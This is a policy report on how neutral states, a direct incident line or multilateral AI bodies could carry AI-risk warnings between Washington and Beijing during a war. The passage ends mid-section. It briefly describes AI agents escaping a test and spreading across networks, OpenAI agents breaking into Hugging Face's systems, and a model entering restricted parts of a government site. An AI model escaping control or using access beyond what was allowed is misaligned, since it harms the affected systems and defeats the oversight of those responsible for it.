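# Third countries and multilateral AI bodies as go-betweens in a US–China war

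## What a go-between would carry, and between whom

States at war often stop speaking directly and send messages through a go-between, a third party that carries information between them, whether or not it also proposes terms. These messages have usually concerned prisoners, ceasefires and the safe passage of civilians. A war between the United States and China, most likely over Taiwan, could add artificial intelligence to that list, because the two sides would also be the two leading AI powers, and either could have an AI accident that the other needed to know about. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) relays a UN finding that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15%.

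No such war has happened, so claims about it have to draw on other wars, how AI bodies work in peacetime, mediation theory, or plain reasoning. More of them rest on plain reasoning than one would like.

Weeks into the war, an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal by taking long chains of actions on its own) might escape from a test at an American company and copy itself from machine to machine through cloud services and shipping software that both economies still use. The company's engineers would know that nobody released it on purpose and roughly how to recognize it. Officials in Beijing would see only unfamiliar American code breaking into Chinese computers in wartime. Washington would want to tell them that the escape was an accident and how to recognize the agent. The problem would be the same with the two countries swapped.

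The war and the spread are fiction, but the escape has a precedent. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts were appointed by the UN General Assembly in February 2026, discussed the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel treated it as a warning about loss of control, when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, and concluded that a local failure could spread across national borders. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not take that uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

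### Why enemies might want to talk, and why they might fail

Washington would have two reasons to send the warning. The agent harms both countries, and Chinese engineers could clean their networks faster if they knew what to look for. Beijing might also mistake the accident for an attack and retaliate. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), AI could make it impossible to say with confidence who launched an attack, and no one knows where states draw their red lines on AI.

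Rivals have shared safety information before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorized nuclear detonation. Both governments gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without exposing weapons secrets. Talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security have also lasted through bad periods, which Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes to "mutual interest, not mutual trust." The Center for American Progress similarly urged the two governments to share their worries about loss of control although they do not trust each other. All of this evidence comes from cold wars and tense peace, when the two sides were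 not shooting at each other.

War would close the embassies, and either government might forbid its officials any contact with the enemy. The engineers who understood the agent would have no one to call. Even if they got a message through, the recipient would have good reason to doubt it, since a state that had released the agent deliberately would send the same one. That state might also list false symptoms so that Chinese defenders would shut down healthy machines. AI also makes forgery easier, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) warns that AI-made disinformation could corrupt the information that crisis communication depends on.

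Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline have gone unanswered even in peacetime, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. This happened in 1999, after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, after two aircraft collided near Hainan Island.

### Five kinds of AI risk information

AI risk information is anything one side could tell the other to reduce danger from AI. The opening case involves at least two kinds, an alert and a reassurance, and there are three more. The five kinds differ in how easily the receiver can check them and how much they reveal.

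An incident alert is a short notice that a serious AI failure has happened and what to look for. Elmgren and Koh, AI policy researchers at IAPS, would reserve the term "AI incident" for a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent large-scale response. That excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a test of eight criteria for deciding which incidents deserve an international response. Three kinds of event trigger a response at once, before anyone has confirmed harm: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control. The idea of automatic triggers comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any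 case of smallpox.

The runaway agent in the opening case would seem to qualify, but a military one might not, because the people designing incident reporting have mostly not covered wartime alerts. Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents and excluded a case of military AI targeting at the second step, because they followed existing regulations, which exempt military systems. Elmgren and Koh likewise want their proposed channel to leave clearly hostile acts by states to other mechanisms.

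A reassurance about intent is a statement such as "we did not do this on purpose" or "we are not preparing to attack," and it need not contain any technical detail. The best-known recent example, from 2020, did not involve AI. American defense officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and they reportedly used the military telephone link between the two countries to calm it, according to Lawfare. A reassurance gives away almost no information, but people tend to want test results alongside it because it proves almost nothing by itself.

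Test results are findings about a particular AI system, such as whether it can help someone build a weapon or whether it evades the people monitoring it. In the opening case, they would include the company's logs from the test that went wrong. Test results are much better evidence than a bare assurance, but they reveal to the enemy what the system can do. Bucknall and colleagues point out that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve information that bears directly on national security.

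Safety methods are techniques that anyone can apply to their own systems, such as ways of testing a model, training it to follow instructions or keeping it inside a closed environment. American and Chinese proposals for sharing them overlap a good deal. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange methods of evaluating models and of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists similar methods and adds techniques for alignment and control. But a safety method can also make a model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. They think it is safer to exchange shared protocols and methods for verifying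 claims about AI.

Finally, a go-between could carry information about vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in software or in an AI model that an attacker could use. In the opening case, the most helpful thing Washington could send might be details of the flaw through which the agent spreads. Chinese engineers could then fix it, but Chinese hackers could also use it against every American machine that still had it. According to Tanner and colleagues, a June 2026 US executive order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry can find and patch such flaws together, but its participants are all on the same side.

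### What a third party can do

A third party's role could range from delivering messages to judging their contents. The simplest go-between is a messenger, who delivers what the sender wrote and adds nothing. A host provides a safe place to meet. Diplomats call both roles "good offices", meaning help that brings parties into contact without proposing terms. Switzerland hosted American and Chinese negotiators in Geneva for tariff talks in May 2025. Swiss ministers met each delegation separately to settle the agenda and logistics. After that, according to The Diplomat's *Thank Switzerland for the China-US Tariff Truce Then Copy Its Playbook* (2025), Swiss officials did not join the talks and drafted none of the text.

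A protecting power is a state that represents one country's interests in another when the two have no diplomatic relations, and it can carry messages between them. Its advantage over an ordinary messenger is that it already has diplomats with regular business in the enemy capital. They could deliver a note about an AI accident along with one about prisoners.

Mediation goes further, because it includes proposing or shaping terms. The Swiss government's *Switzerland's good offices* (2025) describes how Switzerland hosted and co-mediated the 2002 talks on the Bürgenstock that produced a ceasefire for Sudan's Nuba Mountains. In the opening case, a mediator might suggest that both sides hold off on attacking certain data centers until engineers have dealt with the agent.

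An independent assessor examines the evidence and gives a judgment. It might compare code from Chinese machines with the American company's logs, then tell both governments whether the agent looks like an escaped experiment or a weapon. The UN panel did something like this with the Hugging Face breach, though it wrote for the whole world and in peacetime. Unlike a messenger, an assessor needs technical skill and access to material that both belligerents would rather keep secret.

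### The candidates

The candidates are three states (Switzerland, Singapore and the United Kingdom) and four bodies that deal with AI. One of these bodies is the UN panel. Another is the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a research synthesis that Yoshua Bengio chairs, with a secretariat in the UK AI Security Institute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links government bodies that test AI. The newest is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

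| Candidate | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Accepted it as host for the May 2025 tariff talks | Accepted it as host for the same talks |
| Singapore | Sits with it in the Network | Named an expert, as Singapore did, to advise the Safety Report |
| United Kingdom | Ally; sits with it in the Network | Has held an AI dialogue with it; named an expert to advise the Safety Report |
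| UN panel | Opposes: voted against appointing its members | Supports: voted for |
| Safety Report | No nominee on the 2026 advisory panel's published list | Nominee on the list |
| Network | Founding member | Not a member |
| WAICO | Not among the signatories that news reports name | Proposer, founding member and host |

Each entry records something a government did, such as signing, voting or accepting a host. "Opposes" appears only where a government voted or spoke against a body, since a government can stay away for several reasons. The first three rows are states, which a belligerent can't join, so they record its dealings with each state instead of membership.

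The list of the Network's members comes from NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), and the list of the Safety Report's nominees comes from the 2026 edition by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). American academics and companies did help write and review that edition. The UN's account of the February 2026 meeting reports that the vote on the panel was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, and that the US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach." Newsday lists China among those in favor. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) are the sources for WAICO, but neither names all 29 countries. Elmgren and Koh mention the British–Chinese dialogue.

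### Four views

Some researchers doubt that a go-between is the place to start. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the United States and China must first lay the foundation for any global conversation about AI. Elmgren and Koh want a channel between only these two countries, because they lead in frontier AI and each extra party brings its own agenda. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and to open a direct line for AI incidents (the incident channel). The case for direct contact depends on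 that line still working once a war has started.

Others would rely on neutral states, meaning states that take no part in the war and accept the legal duties of neutrality. The argument rests mostly on diplomatic history, and Switzerland has a lot of it. Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in 1985, and the city will host the next international AI summit in June 2027, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). In SATW's *Geneva as a stage*, a Swiss negotiator was asked how far the country could be a neutral mediator on AI between the United States, the European Union and China, and answered that a small country cannot impose ideas and solutions. A messenger would not have to impose anything, but both belligerents would have to keep regarding it as neutral.

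A third group looks to scientists. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the UN panel as a source of independent insight that lets all states "engage on an equal footing," and Bengio and colleagues say the Safety Report is meant to advance a shared understanding of AI risks. On this view, scientists do their useful work before the war. If officials in both capitals have read the same account of how agents escape, they will be less likely to suspect a trick when told that one has escaped. This is a reasonable guess, but no one has tested it in a war.

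The last view gives priority to technical skill, because judging whether a piece of code is an accident requires professional AI testers, many of whom work for the United States and its allies. The British and American institutes have already run a joint testing exercise, and the UK government now coordinates the Network. The United Kingdom would be the obvious assessor on technical competence alone, but Beijing would have to trust an American ally that might itself be in the war. NIST, the US standards agency, says one aim of American participation in the Network is to "counter authoritarian influence."

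## Direct contact between Washington and Beijing

A warning sent through a third party arrives later than one sent directly. It may also be garbled, and more people have a chance to leak it. Researchers who consider these drawbacks decisive would focus on a direct line between the two governments.

To warn Beijing about the runaway agent through a go-between, the company would brief the State Department, which would draft a note and give it to a foreign ambassador. The ambassador's ministry would forward it to its embassy in Beijing, where a diplomat would ask for an appointment. Meanwhile, the agent would keep copying itself. The note would need exact details, such as file names and network addresses, to be useful, so a diplomat who summarized it in good faith could make it worthless. Chinese engineers would have questions, and each question and answer would have to take the same route.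 Both sides would also have reason to spy on the go-between.

Most of that is reasoning, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 offers some support for the point about delay. Washington and Moscow had no direct line, and one of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to arrive in full through the American embassy. No third country handled the letter, and a go-between would presumably have made the wait longer. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline the following June.

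Advocates of direct contact want regular talks as well as a telephone line. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for "a habit of talking" in *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. Writing in more detail for Brookings in July 2026, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander propose "ongoing ties between specialized technical experts" in the key agencies of both countries. The experts would meet regularly and perhaps promise to contact each other between meetings about urgent events. Each side would describe how it tests models and reduces risks, without bargaining or discussing export controls.

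Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that "there will never be a good time for U.S.-China AI diplomacy," but that 2026 is much better than 2024 because Chinese institutions now take the most extreme risks seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has run its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark called the results similar to Anthropic's. Former US officials also expect talks to benefit Washington by giving it insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. A go-between could provide little of that insight, although the prospect of revealing it might make Beijing less keen to talk.

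### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials who, according to Singer, wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

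In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Camp and Bachman (2025) call the results of direct contact modest. The main result came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader's promise depended on the other's. The governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

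Trump then took office, and in April 2025 nobody outside the administration knew whether it would continue the talks, which it did a year later. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and on May 19 China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue.

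Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a reposted Chinese blog essay, retells a September 18 CNN report about a near miss that spring, during the US conflict with Iran. An American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and found it baseless. The essay connects this episode to the agreement reached eight days after CNN's report, but its only evidence is the timing. Neither government has linked the two.

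Negotiators discussed AI in New York on September 20, and Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House published its account of the agreement late on September 25, and the Chinese government published its own on September 26. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the relevant sentences from both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
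|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident line | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference in names may be only a matter of taste. But most researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people, and an official who read it that way might decide that the agreement did not cover an accident with an ordinary model. The wording on the incident line matters more. The White House described the dialogue as already established, but in both texts the governments have only agreed to establish the line.

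Neither government published much else. The Chinese statement was one page long, and the Associated Press called it "light on details" in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The leaders also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

The AI talks are held under trade consultations, an odd place for a channel that might have to work in a war. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry counted the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The Treasury has taken the lead on the American side. In the arrangement's favor, tariff officials have kept talking through a bitter trade dispute. But a war over Taiwan would probably bring sweeping sanctions, and trade consultations would be among the first meetings to stop.

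### Is the line working?

An alert line needs an agreed trigger, people at both ends with the authority to act, and an expected response time. As of mid-November, the governments had not publicly specified any of these. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (November 17, 2026) reports that public statements did not cover staffing, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after an alert.

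It is hard to settle what should trigger an alert between Washington and Beijing. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government site for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. It is unclear from the public texts whether Washington would have owed Beijing an alert if the site had been Chinese. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

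Chinese commentators have raised the same questions. In early October, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, listed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* what the November talks would have to settle, including which model behaviors count as serious loss of control, how soon a government must report them, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't. People involved on the Chinese side told the account that the two governments left specifics for November because time was short in September. The Huxiu essay adds that the two governments disagree about who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, with China insisting on reciprocity. It also says that China has not said which of its agencies would run the line. The essay is a weak source, but its account is consistent with the official texts, which don't address these points.

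Some American analysts want the two governments to define red lines now. One of them, Paul Triolo, hopes for a "crisis management mechanism" covering matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious until the two sides have built a minimum of trust. They may be right about what is achievable, but an alert line needs a trigger on the day it opens, and exchanges about testing methods might take years to produce one.

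Direct contact made little visible progress in November. In a New York speech on November 10, Bessent spoke of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026) and promised a direct channel for serious incidents. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19. There, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

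Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The Shenzhen meeting may have been the November exchange that both texts promised, or it may have replaced it. On November 24, the caption to Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next dialogue as due that month. By early December there was no public sign that the incident channel had opened or been tested, or that either government had named the people who would answer it. Officials may have made arrangements in private, but for planning purposes the channel has only been promised, and a war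 that began this winter would probably begin without it.

### Unanswered calls

If the two governments finish the line, it might perform poorly under strain, as the older lines between them have.

On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island. Calls to Beijing went unanswered, and the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, waited about twelve hours for a meeting with an assistant foreign minister. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. Two decades later, Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, complained that the US–China hotline had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room.

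The longest suspension of military talks between the two countries began on August 5, 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on August 2 and 3. Beijing canceled talks between senior commanders, the annual defense policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. The two defense ministers still met in Cambodia that November. On November 15, 2023, Biden and Xi agreed in California to restore military contacts, and the two countries' top generals spoke by video on December 21, sixteen and a half months after the suspension began.

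In the middle of this period, on February 4, 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with the Chinese defense minister the same day, but Beijing refused. Its defense ministry said the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two countries' defense chiefs did not speak substantively until April 16, 2024. Washington also withheld contact as a penalty when Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a trip to Beijing the day before the shootdown.

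These episodes had different causes. In 2001 Chinese officials were probably waiting for their leaders to decide what to say. In 2022 and 2023 Beijing withheld contact on purpose, to show displeasure. The suspended talks were the kind of routine meeting that advocates of a "habit of talking" recommend, and Beijing suspended them partly because Washington valued them. This is the biggest problem for the view that regular dialogue will keep a line open. A habit of talking helps when officials are unsure what to do, but much less when their leaders have told them to stop.

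An AI alert might get a better response than those calls did. In 2001 and 2023 the Americans wanted something from China, such as the return of a crew or an explanation, whereas Chinese officials who ignored a warning about a runaway agent would leave their own networks exposed. A hotline between two nuclear-armed states worked during combat in May 2025. After four days of strikes between India and Pakistan, Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart on their existing hotline, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. Third countries, including the United States, were also pressing both governments, so the hotline did not end the fighting alone, and the conflict was far shorter than a war over Taiwan might be.

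In every one of the US–China episodes, the embassies stayed open, and diplomats could still talk when the militaries were not talking. Blinken met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks after the US shot down the Chinese balloon. In a war, the two countries would lose this second channel once the embassies closed.

### A line that survives attack

A wartime line could also be destroyed. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow ran through a cable across northern Europe, which a Finnish farmer once ploughed up in peacetime, and in 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite links. In a US–China war, each side would probably attack the other's satellites and networks, and a runaway AI agent could be active in the systems that carried warnings about it.

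The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed CATALINK, which it describes as a "resilient global communications system" for preventing conflict or escalation. Its designers had nuclear crises in mind. Leaders would exchange short encrypted messages on a simple, purpose-built device that did not need the internet. The hardware and software would be open to inspection, so that no government had to trust equipment built by a rival. The messages would travel over a mesh network, in which many relay stations pass each message along on several frequencies. If an attack destroyed some stations, the message would go around them.

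An encrypted text link between the two capitals would suit some kinds of AI risk information better than others. A short message could carry an incident alert or a reassurance about intent, but it could hardly carry the logs of a failed test, which Chinese engineers would most want to see. Encryption would help the recipient confirm that a message came from the right device, which matters more now that AI makes forgery easy, but it would not show that the message was true.

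A hardened line cannot force an official to reply. It would not have helped in 2001 or 2023, when calls failed even though the equipment worked. This matters less for an alert, because a sender who only wants to describe symptoms does not need an answer, and the message can wait until somebody in Beijing reads it. A reassurance is harder, because the sender has to know that it reached someone senior enough to call off a retaliation.

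### When a go-between would be needed

If the incident channel opens, and both governments staff it and keep answering after fighting starts, a go-between would be of little use for urgent technical warnings. It would be slower and less precise, and it would see information that neither side wants others to see.

The case for a go-between rests on the ways direct contact could fail. One belligerent might cut it off to punish the other, or because its leaders feared a public backlash for talking to the enemy. Those leaders might still read a note from a neutral ambassador, much as Washington and Tehran have exchanged messages through Swiss diplomats for decades. The offices that ran the direct line might also be dissolved during the war, particularly if they belonged to a trade mechanism, leaving nobody to rebuild it. Or the recipient might get the message but refuse to believe it, in which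 case a third party would need to be able to examine the evidence to be useful.

Washington could also send the same warning both directly and through a neutral country. If a diplomat from that country delivered an identical text a day later, it would at least confirm to Beijing that the first message was genuine, but one more government would know about the accident.

The gaps in the September agreement would also affect messages sent through a go-between. If the two governments have never agreed on what counts as a serious loss of control, a warning of one from Switzerland or Singapore would be as unclear as a warning from the United States. The definitions that negotiators put off until November would therefore be worth finishing even if the direct line failed on the first day of a war.

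## Neutral states as messengers: Switzerland and Singapore

If the incident channel failed and the embassies closed, each government could ask a neutral state to act as its protecting power in the enemy's capital. Switzerland has more experience of this work than any other country. During the Second World War it represented the interests of 35 states, and it has represented the United States in Iran since 1980. It has sometimes represented both sides of a dispute, as it did for the United States and Cuba from 1991 to 2015.

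### The rules for a protecting power

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which binds both the United States and China, sets the rules for protecting powers. Under Article 45, a state that has lost its embassy may entrust the building, the archives and the protection of its interests to a third state "acceptable to the receiving State," meaning the government of the country where the embassy stood. That government must protect the empty building, even during an armed conflict. Article 46 requires the protecting power to get the same government's consent before it starts work.

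Switzerland could represent American interests in China only if Washington asked, Bern accepted and Beijing agreed. China would need a separate arrangement for its interests in the United States and might pick a different country, as Iran did. The Iranian interests section is in Pakistan's embassy in Washington. Either belligerent could also refuse, as Russia did in 2022 when Switzerland offered to represent Ukraine in Moscow.

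Neither article mentions carrying messages. The custom grew out of having diplomats in place, and the Swiss foreign ministry (the FDFA) applies the same condition to it. Switzerland can offer to act as a go-between or respond to a request, "provided that all those involved agree," in the ministry's words as quoted by the news site SpaceWar. The American note about the runaway agent would travel through Bern to the Swiss embassy in Beijing over an encrypted Swiss line. The Swiss ambassador would hand it to the Chinese foreign ministry, which would have to pass it to officials who could act on it.

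The handover could also take place in Bern, where China would probably keep its embassy. The Swiss would call in the Chinese ambassador, which would help if fighting had cut off their own embassy in Beijing.

The Swiss ambassador could not warn Chinese engineers directly without Beijing's permission, because Article 41 of the convention requires diplomats to do official business through the foreign ministry or another ministry that the two governments have agreed on. Before a war, Switzerland would ideally get permission to contact a Chinese cybersecurity agency directly. Article 27 lets an embassy send messages in code, but the embassy needs its host's consent to use a radio transmitter, and radio might be all that still worked once the cables were cut. Embassy staff must also obey local law and stay out of domestic politics, so they could not collect samples of the agent from Chinese companies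 on their own initiative. As a neutral state, Switzerland may not give military help to either belligerent.

By custom, the carrier does not change the sender's text or show it to anyone else. But Swissinfo's *‘Crown jewel’ or diplomatic relic?* describes Swiss diplomats passing official American messages to Iran "occasionally with contextual explanation." The content of these explanations is unclear, because the ministry discloses almost nothing about how the mandate works in practice.

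### Japan's surrender, August 1945

Japan and the Allies used neutral states to exchange the messages that ended the Second World War in the Pacific. On August 10, 1945, the day after the atomic bombing of Nagasaki, Japan's foreign ministry cabled its legations in Bern and Stockholm, offering to accept the Allied terms if the emperor kept his sovereign prerogatives. The Swiss passed the offer to the United States and China, and the Swedes passed it to Britain and the Soviet Union. In Washington, the Swiss chargé d'affaires, Max Grässli, gave the text to Secretary of State James Byrnes. Byrnes replied through Grässli on August 11, and Japan accepted on August 14.

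Both governments monitored each other's broadcasts, and each time the news came by radio first.

| Message | First heard by radio | Official copy through Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's conditional offer | August 10, 7:33 a.m. in Washington | Later on August 10 |
| The Allied reply | August 12, soon after midnight in Tokyo | August 12, early evening in Tokyo |
| Japan's acceptance | August 14, 1:49 a.m. in Washington (a news flash that it was coming) | August 14, soon after 6 p.m. in Washington |

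The cable with Japan's acceptance left Tokyo at about 11 p.m. local time and took roughly eight hours to reach Byrnes through Bern. American bombers burned the city of Kumagaya while the cable was on its way.

President Truman still waited for the Swiss copy before he announced the surrender at 7 p.m. The note committed the Japanese government, whereas a broadcast might have been a rumor or the work of one faction in Tokyo. A government with an AI emergency could likewise publish the agent's symptoms and confirm them in a formal note through Bern, if it did not mind the whole world knowing them.

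Grässli and his colleagues delivered the wording intact, but Japanese officials disagreed over how to translate it. Byrnes had written that the emperor's authority would be "subject to" the Allied commander. Foreign ministry officials, who wanted to end the war, chose a mild Japanese phrase for this, while the army argued from its own harsher translation. A warning that an American system was "out of control" could divide Chinese officials in the same way.

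In other respects these messages were easy to carry. They were short and needed no technical knowledge, and by then most of Japan's civilian leaders wanted peace. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's diplomatic cables, so Washington could compare the messages Grässli delivered with those Tokyo had sent.

### Tehran, January 2020

The United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad airport at about 1 a.m. on January 3, 2020. The Wall Street Journal reported a week later that an American message urging Iran not to escalate had reached the Swiss embassy in Tehran by encrypted fax within hours. The Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, delivered it by hand to Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, that morning. Zarif complained on television that the envoy had brought a "foolish" message, and said Iran had given him a written reply that same evening.

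On January 8 Iran fired missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. None of the troops died, and both governments then stopped their attacks. A former Swiss ambassador who once handled such secret communications wrote in Fortune (2026) that the Trump administration had relied on the Swiss channel to contain the situation. The former ambassador was not a witness, though, and could "only assume" that the encrypted messages went through the Tehran embassy. It is hard to tell how much the channel contributed, because Iran had also warned the Iraqi government before it fired, which gave the Americans time to take cover.

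A few hours after the missile strike, an Iranian air defense crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for an attack and shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied responsibility for three days. The Swiss channel was open the whole time, but a go-between can pass on only what a government is willing to admit. An AI developer or its government might also deny an accident until the evidence became overwhelming, and by then an alert would be much less useful.

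### The war with Iran in 2026

The war that began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, is a closer parallel to a US–China war than either earlier case. The United States would again be a belligerent, and the Swiss mandate was already in place when the war began. The FDFA said in January that the channel was "open" and "being used". On February 26, American and Iranian negotiators held a third round of indirect talks in Geneva through Omani go-betweens.

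The Swiss channel stayed open after the bombing began. On March 2 the ministry told Reuters (2026) that it "operates in both directions." The ministry's running log, FDFA's *Situation in the Middle East* (2026), records, however, that the embassy in Tehran had cut its Swiss staff from 14 to 10 by the first day of the war. Four more people left on March 3. On March 11 the ministry closed the embassy, and the ambassador and the last five Swiss employees left Iran by land. A small team returned in late April. The ministry had also closed the embassy in June 2025, during an earlier round of fighting between Israel and Iran, and reopened it 16 days later after consulting Washington and Tehran (FDFA, 2025).

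The ministry promised to keep the channel open even with the embassy closed. It did not explain how, but Iran had an ambassador in Switzerland, so the two governments could have met there. In a war over Taiwan, the Swiss might also have to leave Beijing, and the handover in Bern would then become the main route for messages.

Nobody outside the three governments knows what the channel carried in 2026. The ministry declines to comment on specific activities, citing confidentiality. The war is therefore good evidence that a protecting power can keep a channel open through weeks of bombing, but it doesn't show whether the messages changed anything.

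The Swiss government also had to show that it was neutral. On March 14 it rejected two American requests to fly military aircraft over Switzerland because the flights were related to the war. It approved three others, for a maintenance flight and two transport flights. Switzerland was representing American interests in Iran at the time, and the United States did not transfer that role to another country.

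#### Why Pakistan and Qatar became the mediators

Other countries did the visible diplomacy. Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it for the Associated Press in *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the U.S.-Iran deal*, using anonymous interviews with three Pakistani officials, two regional officials and a diplomat. Some of these sources had reason to flatter their own governments, but the outline is plausible.

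Oman and Qatar had mediated earlier talks, but early in the war Iran fired on Gulf countries, many of which host American forces. Qatar refused to mediate while under attack. Pakistan had seldom mediated at this level, but it borders Iran and gets on well with both Tehran and Washington, and its army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, had a direct line to Trump. Pakistani negotiators relayed messages over a secure system and warned their staff that a leak could mean life in prison. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on April 8, and their representatives met in Islamabad days later. In mid-May, once the strikes on Qatar had stopped, both sides asked it to help.

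The mediators did things that a protecting power normally would not. On June 7 Pakistan's interior minister was in Tehran with a message urging Iran's supreme leader, who was in hiding, to accept a deal. On June 11 a plane carrying Qatari negotiators was stranded on the runway in Tehran while the two sides exchanged strikes. Qatar's emir asked Trump directly to hold off, and Trump canceled his planned strikes. Three days later, after Israel bombed Beirut, the Qataris talked Iran out of retaliating.

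Pakistan and Qatar became go-betweens because they could reach the leaders and change their minds. The quiet Swiss channel would suit an incident alert well, but a reassurance meant to stop a retaliation is closer to what happened on June 11. Few foreign leaders could reach both the American and Chinese presidents by phone during a war between their countries.

#### Switzerland as host, and the talks since

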